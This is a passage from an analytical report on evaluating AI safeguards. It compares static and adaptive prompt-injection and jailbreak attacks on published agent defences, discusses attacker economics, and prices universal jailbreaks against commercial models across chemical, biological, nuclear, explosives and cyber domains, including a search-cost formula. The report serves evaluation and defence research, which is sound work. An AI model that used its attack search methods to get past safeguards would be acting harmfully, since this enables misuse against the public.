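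The bound applies only to the search method that produced it. Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs gives the formal reason in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July 2026. Harmful answers might cluster among inputs that the test almost never samples but attackers use constantly. A clean result then puts no limit on harm in real use, unless the tester has some reason to think that the test inputs resemble the ones used in practice. So 360,000 failed random attempts wouldn't rule out the success of a prompt that a specialist had designed for this filter.

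Most of Kaur's paper concerns how far one clean result should change a reader's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either at some rate *p* or at half that rate. A clean result on *n* prompts multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by

[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. At a rate of 1%, a clean sheet on AdvBench cuts the odds of the worse hypothesis about fourteenfold. At 0.1%, it multiplies them by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. Kaur's figures show how quickly the requirement grows:

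| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of a clean sheet on 520 prompts | Prompts needed for a tenfold shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Real lists also provide less information than their length suggests, because their writers produce many variants of the same few templates. With 25 variants per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

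Kaur still considers an ordinary benchmark large enough for harms that occur in about 1% of answers. One harmful answer in 520 then counts in the model's favour, since a model with a 1% rate would give about five. That is sensible for insults or bad medical advice, but it would be a strange way to judge help with a weapon, where an attacker may need to succeed only once. In that case, Kaur treats a harmful answer that testers can reproduce as strong evidence that the model is able to produce it, which no number of clean results can disprove.

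The same mathematics applies to adaptive testing, with one change that evaluators could easily overlook. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial and not 100. A second trial requires somebody else to start from nothing. But a single adaptive trial can provide strong evidence. In Kaur's invented example, a red team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If it fails against a new system, the odds that the system is weak fall ninefold. A static list would need about 4,400 prompts to shift the odds that far at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the red team breaks 90% of weak systems and 85% of strong ones, five separate failed campaigns shift the odds less than one failure did in the first case.

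An attack success rate alone therefore doesn't show how much evidence of safety a failed attack provides. To measure that, evaluators would have to test their red team on a model with a known weakness and publish how often it finds the weakness. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report the result. The estimate for strong systems is harder to get because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. Kaur also concedes that the mathematics dates from 1983, that the harm rates are assumptions, and that nobody yet knows how adaptive search scales when harmful answers are very rare.

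Gilmer and colleagues suggest an easier check. A stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one, so if a defence appears to resist the stronger attacker better than the weaker one, the test was incomplete. For example, if an adaptive red team gets fewer answers out of a chatbot than a stored list of attacks did, on the same questions and with at least as many attempts, the team has not searched well.

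### Why most possible attacks never happen

Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, ask why most Internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year despite having bad security habits. This would make no sense if attackers always found the weakest point. Their explanation is that an attacker who works on a mass scale has to make a profit on average. Someone who knows your dog's name may occasionally get into your bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

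Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that a financially motivated attacker continues only if the average gain exceeds the cost, where the average includes failed attacks and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. The last step is often the hardest. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a thousand stolen passwords still needs accomplices to move the money. Herley also notes that two billion users can't each have an attacker who persistently targets only them, because there are far fewer attackers than users. Requiring everyone to block every possible attack therefore creates a lot of useless work and gives no guidance on what to do first.

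This argument is weaker for jailbreaks than for stolen passwords, because a password thief has to find the few profitable victims among millions of people, while anyone who wants to jailbreak a leading chatbot knows where it is. Herley distinguishes attacks that need fresh effort for each victim from scalable ones, whose cost barely grows with the number of targets, and thinks everyone must defend against the scalable kind. A universal jailbreak is like a scalable attack because one person can find it and thousands can use it. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* says that even attackers who put effort into each target can do well when a few targets have very high value and everyone can see which they are. The few most capable AI models fit that description.

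Prompt injection is closer to Herley's original setting, since the attacker must find users who have something worth stealing and whose agents will read the planted text. His point about turning access into money also has a parallel in weapons risks, because someone who gets a correct answer about a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and skill to make a weapon. A test that counts harmful answers may therefore overstate what a successful bypass is worth to the attacker.

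Another economic objection is that attackers exist but are unlikely to bother searching for new bypasses. Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that a new exploit requires a large initial investment, so mass attackers should prefer easy vulnerabilities, use only one per version of a program, and be slow to develop new exploits. Data on two million attack signatures supported these predictions. If jailbreakers behave the same way, most will reuse jailbreaks already in circulation, and a static test with up-to-date jailbreaks would imitate them fairly well, though it would not imitate the people who find new ones.

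Herley limits his own argument. If an attack costs nothing or the gain is infinite, the profit condition rules nothing out, and he considers worst-case assumptions appropriate in "high-assurance settings". He also leaves aside attackers who want something other than money. A terrorist group doesn't need a profit, so it may spend its whole budget on a single success. Society's loss is also separate from the attacker's gain. An attack worth only $10,000 to the attacker may cost everyone else billions, so a defender may have good reason to prepare for an attacker who is quite unlikely to appear.

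The cost of an attack can also fall. In *Failure got cheap*, a blog post about a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues, Vauda describes their simple model, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and exploiting the flaw. If AI sharply reduces that cost, targets that were never worth attacking become profitable. Florêncio and Herley's explanation would still be correct, but it would account for the safety of fewer people. An attacker who uses one model to search for jailbreaks in another benefits from the same fall in cost.

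### Claims that nobody can refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation can prove a system secure, since a successful attack may not have happened yet. The claim that a precaution is *necessary* therefore cannot be refuted, because a critic would have to identify a system that is secure without it. As a result, the list of requirements can grow as new attacks appear, but no evidence ever shortens it. Herley's example is the advice to use a different random password for every account, which for 100 accounts would mean memorising the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi.

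The requirement that "safeguards must withstand a determined adaptive attacker" can justify demanding more safeguards whatever a test finds. If the safeguards fail, the developer needs more of them, and if they hold, a critic can say the attacker wasn't determined enough. Herley cites "a sufficiently motivated attacker" as a condition so elastic that nobody can show it has been met. A regulator who relied on such a requirement could keep raising it without ever learning whether doing so had prevented any harm.

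A developer can make a safety claim refutable by stating its conditions in advance. For example, a red team could refute this claim in two weeks: "A team of three with biology degrees, $30,000 and two weeks will not get usable answers to more than two of these ten questions." Herley objects to claims that a protection is necessary, but he accepts that a successful attack refutes a claim that one is sufficient. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) builds on the same asymmetry. It compares security claims to scientific theories, which improve as people find counterexamples and revise them. On that view, a red team's job is to supply counterexamples, and a developer learns more from a team that tries hard to find one.

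Herley's demand also applies to adaptive testing. Its supporters should be able to describe results that would show it to be a waste of money. For example, if static and adaptive tests consistently led to the same verdict on the same systems, regulators could drop the more expensive one.

### Realistic attackers

Gilmer and colleagues object to attackers that researchers invent for convenience. Many papers on image classifiers warned that someone could subtly alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. That takes expertise and may not work, whereas anybody can knock the sign over. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make an undetectable change and found no compelling example. They want each study to name a plausible attacker with a goal, limits on what they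 can do, and at least one real system to attack.

Adaptive tests of AI safeguards can fail this standard in similar ways. A red team that keeps its accounts after 50 obvious violations doesn't represent a real attacker on a platform with working bans, unless the evaluators add a penalty for lost accounts, as Clymer and colleagues do. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that a limit on attempts is a fair assumption for social media sites, which might ban an attacker after the first prohibited upload. Evaluators also shouldn't treat an elaborate jailbreak as important if the attacker could get the same answer from a library.

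How often attacks happen also matters. Ian Goodfellow thinks it is too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. In his example, a hardened image classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures than an unprotected one, so it is the better choice only if attackers of the expected kind are present at least 7.1% of the time. This calculation counts every mistake as equally bad. For a chatbot that might help with a weapon, one failure may outweigh a very large number of false refusals, in which case the break-even frequency would be far lower.

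*The Iterated Weakest Link* asks whether it can be rational to let some attacks succeed instead of overinvesting in defence. A developer might wait to see which jailbreaks people use and then block those. The developer would need to survive the attacks it learns from, as would the reactive defender in the model by Barth and colleagues.

### Three facts that would justify the assumption

A regulator who requires adaptive tests makes developers pay for them. These tests can improve decisions only if static scores are misleading, success is worth more to an attacker than the search costs, and some attackers are able to search. All three conditions have to hold for the same kind of attacker and the same harm. For instance, evidence about fraudsters who jailbreak chatbots for profit doesn't settle what to assume about biological weapons.

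Static scores, which come from testing a system against a stored list of prompts, are misleading if they would lead someone to approve the wrong system. This happens when a system that looks safe on the list breaks easily under an adaptive search, or when the better of two systems on the list is the worse one under search. A higher success rate for adaptive attackers doesn't by itself make static scores misleading. If adaptive attackers always succeeded exactly ten times as often as stored prompts, a regulator could run the static test and multiply the result by ten. Experiments that run both kinds of test on the same defences can show whether static scores mislead.

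To compare cost and value, the attacker's cost is (*c* + *qA*)/*p*, from the earlier formula, as long as *p* comes from the method the attacker would use. The value is what the model adds beyond the attacker's other options. Somebody who could get equivalent help from an unprotected open-weight model for $100 has no reason to spend $250 on a jailbreak, however much they want the result. The comparison can change within months, because a patch raises the cost of searching and better search tools lower it. A more capable model also raises the value of a success, so safeguards that deterred attackers from the old model may not deter them from the new one.

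To search for bypasses, attackers need skill, money and a reason to use AI at all. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that sophisticated groups may find it easier to pursue their goals directly while models don't greatly exceed human experts, but that they would invest heavily once a model offered something new or saved enough work. The number of capable attackers matters less if they publish the jailbreaks they find. The existence of such attackers is also the hardest of the three facts to disprove. Herley's asymmetry applies, because one documented case shows that they exist, while a year without any may mean only that nobody noticed them. A regulator who wanted the option of relaxing the requirement would have to decide beforehand how long a period without a documented case would be enough, and what monitoring would be needed during it.

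## Experiments comparing fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences

Researchers compared fixed and adaptive attacks on image classifiers before they did so on language models. According to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers had reported high robustness for many image-classifier defences, but Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that these defences failed once an attacker adapted to them. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tested them adaptively. So an adaptive test can still miss a serious weakness, especially if the designers run it themselves.

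### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on twelve published defences for language models. Three of the defences add wording to the model's prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate model as a filter, and two run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against ten of the twelve, on at least one underlying model. Against PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, they succeeded 71% of the time. Data Sentinel needed a different measure: the attacker got the model to do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

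Eight of the twelve defences faced an automated search in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles simulated email, workplace chat and travel bookings. The search had up to 800 tries at each scenario. Successful searches usually succeeded early, with a median of 13 to 110 tries before the first success, depending on the defence and the model. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON, one of the two secret checks, succeeded against it 76% of the time, and knowing its design and code raised that to 95%.

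Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents in the same benchmark. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them which defence, if any, they were facing. The contestants and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded on each of them, while the search succeeded on 69%. Many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once, so this doesn't prove that people are better attackers. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

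Counting individual submissions gives a very different impression. On one challenge with GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% of submissions worked, although at least one attacker succeeded.

### A cheaper attacker

Ma and colleagues object that people helped to produce many of these attacks, so other researchers can't easily repeat the test. Their own attacker is a language model that gets six rounds to improve each piece of planted text. After each round it receives only the text's success rate, with no information about which defence is in place. They ran it against ten defences on five models, using 389 combinations of a user's request and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. They also measured how many ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack, to see how much each defence impaired normal use.

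These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the five models without a defence. The static attack is a template that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | How it works | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt wording | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
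| Reminder | Prompt wording | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Progent | Limits on actions | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Limits on actions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | Limits on actions | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Limits on actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

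PIGuard stopped every static attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. The last four defences did much better. They restrict what the agent may do, so they don't have to recognise an attack. For instance, ROPE blocks a sensitive action if a key detail, such as the recipient of a payment, came from an untrusted document instead of the user. Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks were bound to fail against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results therefore don't show that an adaptive attacker beats every kind of defence.

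Protection of this kind can sharply reduce how many ordinary tasks a model completes. CaMeL cut GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 66.7% to 26.3%. In the table, Progent and ROPE lowered it by only 3.5 and 7.1 percentage points. But on a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Progent cut the rate from 46.7% to 6.7%, while ROPE cut it only to 43.3%. *AutoDojo* shares some authors with ROPE, which is a reason to want an outside test, though it also shares some with PIGuard and DRIFT, which did worse.

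The choice of underlying model can matter more than the choice of defence. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, 0.3% of static attacks and 1.8% of adaptive ones succeeded, so adding a defence could improve security only slightly. Yet the DRIFT defence reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Haiku completed from 70.2% to 45.6%.

The adaptive attack's success rate also depended on the user's request. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 17% of cases where the user had specified everything the agent should do, and in 54% of cases where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document asked for. The 54% figure comes from only 24 cases built on four requests, but undefended agents show a similar gap. The static attack never succeeded on either kind of request, so its results did not reveal that one was riskier.

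### When the adaptive attack did worse

In five of the eleven rows above, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the static one. The gap was larger on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the static attack succeeded 50.4% of the time against an undefended agent and the adaptive attack 34.7%. This seems odd, because an adaptive attacker could have used the template.

Ma and colleagues started their search from the template and two earlier kinds of attack, but required it to return something new because they wanted to measure what adaptation adds to existing attacks. They think the template does well against weak defences because it is blunt, and unprotected models tend to follow blunt commands. The search produces subtler attacks, which avoid detection more often but are less effective at getting the agent to obey. Because the search had to return something new, the results fail Gilmer and colleagues'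 check that a stronger attacker should never do worse than a weaker one. An estimate of what a real attacker could achieve should use the better of the template's and the search's results for each target.

Two smaller limitations also make the low scores less reliable. Progent and DRIFT both rely on a second language model, and to save money the researchers developed their attacks against a cheaper model than the one they used in the final test. An attacker who had practised against the final configuration might have done better. The researchers also ran the evaluation only once, so a difference as small as the one between 8.2% and 7.7% for Progent may be chance.

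Adaptive attacks vary widely in strength, which is a bigger problem for anyone writing a rule. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive attacks the same number of tries as their own. The best succeeded against undefended GPT-4o-mini 23.1% of the time, less than half as often as the static template. Two of these attacks did better with the larger budgets their inventors had used. Still, a developer could satisfy a rule that only requires "adaptive testing" with an attack weaker than a stored prompt. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to run known attacks too and report whichever result is worse for the safeguard.

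### Learning or just trying again

An adaptive attacker usually gets more tries than a static test allows, so part of its advantage may come from persistence. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports separate tests of new attacks and of repeated attempts. The agent tested ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version had. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. That attack also worked without adjustment in three other simulated settings.

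In the other test, CAISI repeated attacks with five different goals, such as running a malicious program or stealing files, 25 times each without changing them. The average success rate rose from 57% on one try to 80% over 25 tries, because a model can respond differently to the same text. If every try had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. The average reached only 80%, so some attacks must have failed on nearly every try.

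Repetition helps much less when an attack hardly ever works the first time. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had one language model try to make another break a rule, for example by revealing a password, in 21 invented scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered earlier rounds and the defender did not, as when somebody keeps opening a new chat. In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4, and in 1% against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. Their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gives a slightly higher range for the 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.

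Jain and colleagues then ran a control to isolate the effect of learning. On three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. Attackers with the same 15 tries but no record of what had happened succeeded in none. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that adaptation itself matters, although the sample is small. The scenarios had also been revised so that successes could emerge over several rounds. The gap between round one and round fifteen is therefore partly a product of the design, and the revision may have helped the attackers that could learn.

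The attacker's skill also affects the result. In an open competition on the same 21 scenarios, every team used the same model but wrote its own program for attacking or defending. Success rates differed by 23 percentage points between attacking programs, almost as much as the 27 points between defending programs. A company could therefore make a safeguard look much stronger by testing it against a weak attacker.

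Anthropic has made a related criticism of safety tests in general. Business Standard reports that in a paper dated November 13, 2026, the company argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A model might refuse at first and then give in after several follow-up questions. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and respond to each answer, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. Under that rule, a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail, so two companies' results are comparable only if their conversations are about equally long.

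Some of Anthropic's other complaints are about problems that adaptive attacks wouldn't solve. If test questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model may pass because it was trained on them, and new questions would fix that without any attacker. A model that refuses every question about suicide will score well on refusals but fail a person who needs help. A tester who checks only whether attacks succeed would also miss that failure.

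### Whether the ranking changes

The results for GPT-4o-mini show that a regulator couldn't correct static scores by multiplying them all by the same factor. The adaptive rate is 0.7 times the static rate for ROPE and 2.7 times for DataFilter. For PIGuard, the static rate is zero and the adaptive rate is 28%, so no multiplier would work.

Switching from the static to the adaptive attack changes the defences' scores more than their order. The ten defences in the table form 45 pairs, and the order reverses in six of them. The adaptive attack also breaks the tie between PIGuard and CaMeL, which both scored zero under the static attack. Four of the six reversals involve PIGuard. In the other two, the static scores were within four points of each other, so the original order may have been due to chance.

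But even a single reversal can cause a bad decision. Somebody choosing by static scores would prefer PIGuard, which let through 0% of attacks, to Progent, which let through 8.2%. Under the adaptive attack, PIGuard let through more than three times as many attacks as Progent, and the agent also completed far fewer ordinary tasks with it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the mistake would have made little difference to security, since the two defences' scores under the adaptive attack were within about a percentage point of each other.

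Static scores seem useful for identifying the worst defences but poor for distinguishing between those that score near zero. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two defences that had allowed no static attacks were also the two best under the automated search, but one still failed in 71% of cases and the other in 89%. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even with no defence. Under the search, success rates ranged from 47% to 81%, and one filter did slightly worse than no defence. A regulator is most likely to need help comparing defences that score near zero, since few developers would submit a system that fails a well-known list of prompts.

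Static tests struggle here partly because attacks are often suited to the system they were developed against. Jain and colleagues saved 62 successful attack sequences and replayed them unchanged. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the same model, but in only 12% against a different one. Transfer also depended on which model the sequences were developed against. Those developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. If an evaluator built a shared list of attacks by attacking Gemini, GPT-5.4 would look very safe on it, partly because of how the list was made.

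Rankings of commercial models can also change with the type of attack. Cisco tested 15 of them with single prompts and with conversations of several turns. Attack success rates ranged from about 2% to 65% on single prompts and from 8% to 88% in conversations, and the models ranked differently in the two tests. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need more protection, but it used the same set-up for every model, which makes the change in ranking harder to dismiss.

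Adaptive tests can also rank the same models differently depending on the scenario. In a follow-up to one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, where the defender had to protect a password, Opus failed 38 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 failed 14 and Gemini failed 12. In another scenario, where the attacker falsely claimed authority, Opus never failed, GPT-5.4 failed once and Gemini failed 47 times. Averaging these results would hide the weakness that an attacker would use. It makes more sense to rank models separately for each kind of harm, and to look at the worst results as well as the average.

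### From published defences to commercial products

Most of these experiments test one defence at a time, but leading chatbots have several layers of safeguards. Only one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The automated search bypassed it 90% of the time when it protected Gemini 2.5 Pro and 56% of the time when it protected GPT-5 Mini.

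Their data include some two-layer systems. One of the twelve defences, MetaSecAlign, is a version of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 that its developers trained to resist injections. Nasr and colleagues tested it and ordinary Llama 3.3 behind the same seven outside defences, including filters. With Model Armor in front, the search succeeded 82% of the time against either model, but the median number of tries rose from 22 for ordinary Llama to 70 for MetaSecAlign. With PIGuard, the median rose from 45 to 93, and the success rate rose from 61% to 64%. Across all seven, attacks on MetaSecAlign took two to six times as many tries, but the eventual success rate was never more than 11 percentage points lower.

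Those extra tries carried almost no penalty for the attacker in these tests. On a platform that bans suspicious users, each try would risk a ban, so a layer that only slows attackers down may work better in a commercial product than in a benchmark. Nasr and colleagues' search also had access to each filter's confidence that it had found an attack, which a company would normally hide. But hiding it may not help much. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacker PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, apparently because it concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote text that the agent then ignored.

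A company can also keep a record of what a user has tried before. Jain and colleagues tested this with an Opus attacker in 54 contests under each condition. The attacker succeeded in 57% of contests when the defender had no record of earlier rounds and in 31% when it had one. When the researchers rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a defender with a record, the rate fell to 15%, which suggests that the new instructions were poor. Someone who opens a new account for each attempt would presumably avoid this defence, unless the company can link the accounts.

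Commercial models fit the general pattern. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% was on a model that Anthropic was selling at the time, and Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*, reports that contestants in a large public competition broke all 13 of the leading models they attacked. But these were again tests of whether a third party can hijack an agent, as were all of Ma and colleagues' tests and ten of the twelve by Nasr and colleagues. The other two tested jailbreaks, and the attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time on a general list of harmful requests, ranging from weapons to spam. Neither defence was a commercial filter built specifically to block help with biological weapons, and an answer could count as harmful without being accurate enough to help anyone build such a weapon.

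## How attack success rises with spending

Each success rate in those experiments applies to one budget, such as six rounds of rewriting or 800 tries. A regulator worried about an attacker with $30,000 also needs to know the success rates at other budgets. One safeguard may fail within a few tries, while with another, spending ten times as much may get the attacker only a few more answers. Plotting an attack's success rate against its cost shows this difference.

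### Risk-compute curves

*Risk Under Pressure* measures the resources an attack uses by counting floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. A model with *N* parameters performs about 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens (words or pieces of words), so a 250-token reply from a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 3.5 trillion. Attacks that use the model's weights also run the calculation backwards, which takes about twice as many operations as running it forwards. If a second model writes the prompts, its operations count too.

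The attacker gets up to ten queries for each harmful request. For several query limits between zero and ten, the researchers calculate the average computation used per request and the risk, which is the share of requests the model has answered within that limit. They plot risk against computation to get a risk-compute curve. "Compute to 50% risk" is the average computation per request where the curve first reaches 50% risk. If it never does, they record the value as infinite, which means only that ten queries weren't enough.

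The table compares three attacks tried on a standard list of 200 harmful requests. One uses ready-made templates, one has a second model rewrite the prompt after each reply, and one needs the target model's weights. For each attack, the table shows the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in trillions of operations, followed by the share of requests answered after ten queries.

| Model | Templates | Rewriting | Using the weights |
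|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 20.0 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22.8 (94%) | 38.9 (97%) | 399.7 (73%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 21.2 (86%) | 31.3 (98%) | Infinite (36%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 24.5 (83%) | 44.8 (75%) | 189.0 (67%) |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, early training stage | 52.4 (50%) | Infinite (42%) | Infinite (31%) |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, final version | 25.7 (90%) | 72.4 (79%) | 503.6 (54%) |

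The larger Qwen2.5 model is 20 times as hard to break as the smaller one when the attack uses the model's weights, but only 2.8 times as hard when it uses templates, which a sensible attacker would choose. Most of the twentyfold difference comes from measuring difficulty in operations. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each query takes about 15 times as many operations whether or not the model resists.

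Extra safety training raised the cost of the rewriting attack on Qwen3 by 43% and of the template attack by 16%, but it also raised the success rate of the attack that uses the weights from 36% to 67%. For the model with extra safety training, the template attack needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% risk on harassment as on cybercrime. The final version of Tulu 3 was much easier to break than the early one, so developers who test one version of a model and release another may underestimate the risk.

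These curves cover only the beginning of a serious search. The models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and none of the attacks was designed for a particular defence. Going by the reported running times, even the most compute-intensive attack took about three minutes per request on one graphics card. The absolute figures also need some caution. The formula includes the compute used to grade the answers, but at the stated model sizes a single grading would take about 30 trillion operations, which is more than several of the totals in the table. Those totals therefore can't include all the compute used for grading.

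### When the defender spends more too

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) varied how much compute the attacker and the defender used. The defender used adversarial training, which means repeatedly attacking one's own model and training it on the attacked examples. Most tasks were classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam, and an attack succeeded if it turned a right answer into a wrong one.

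Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's computation, both before and after adversarial training. Evaluators could therefore measure success at several small amounts of computation and make a cautious estimate for a larger amount. Adversarial training did help. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the computation needed to train the original model succeeded about 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

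Howe and colleagues then measured how much more an attacker must spend to keep a 2% success rate as the defender spends more. On the spam task, the relationship is roughly

*A* ∝ *D*<sup>*s*</sup>,

where *A* is the attacker's computation, *D* is the computation spent on adversarial training, and *s* was below 1 for every model size they studied. If the defender doubles *D*, the attacker therefore has to less than double *A*. With an invented value of *s* = 0.5, doubling the defender's spending raises the attacker's by only 41%, and a defender who wants to double the attacker's costs has to spend four times as much.

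This result compares rates of growth, not total spending. The defender pays for training once, while the attacker in these experiments pays again for every email. In the spam example, adversarial training cost about as much as ten attacks. Even if the attacker gains each time both sides double their spending, the defender could still have the advantage over thousands of attackers working separately, though not over thousands who share one universal jailbreak. Larger models also shifted the advantage towards the defender, and if that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would cost more than defending it.

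It is unknown whether the trend has continued, because Howe and colleagues used old models, the Pythia family from 2023 and the Qwen2.5 family from 2024. These had at most 14 billion parameters and no separate filters. The work on classifiers remains relevant to the filters around commercial chatbots, which are often classifiers. Training against one attack protected models against a weaker one, but no model, whatever its size, reliably resisted an attack that differed enough from those in its training data.

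### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI, the non-profit where most of that team worked, put prices on attacks against leading commercial models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 attack components, mostly adapted from public sources, that can form more than 100 million valid combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500 from components that tend to work. They tried all 1,500 on each model without tuning either set to any particular model.

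The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the researchers tested in three stages. An attack first had to get answers to at least four of eight requests in a domain, then to at least half of 24 new ones. The researchers tested attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests in that domain. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak, even if it worked in no other domain.

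| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

When the researchers repeated each request ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 more technical requests at least once. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

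The $58 and $278 are averages, the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and may waste money on several versions of the same idea. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore model an attacker who works through the attacks in random order. This attacker tries each one on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise continues to 103 requests. That is enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that only just reaches 75%. The expected cost is

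*c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × *m* × *R*,

where *c* is the price of a query, *s* is the share of attacks that pass the first trial, *m* is the number of attacks the attacker goes through before confirming one, and *R* is a correction of at least 1 for successes that resemble each other. Suppose that a query costs $0.05, one attack in ten passes the first trial, one in 100 turns out to be universal, and *R* is 1.5 (all invented numbers). The attacker then uses 17.5 queries per attack on average and spends about $131.

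For this attacker, the appendix gives the following costs by domain:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

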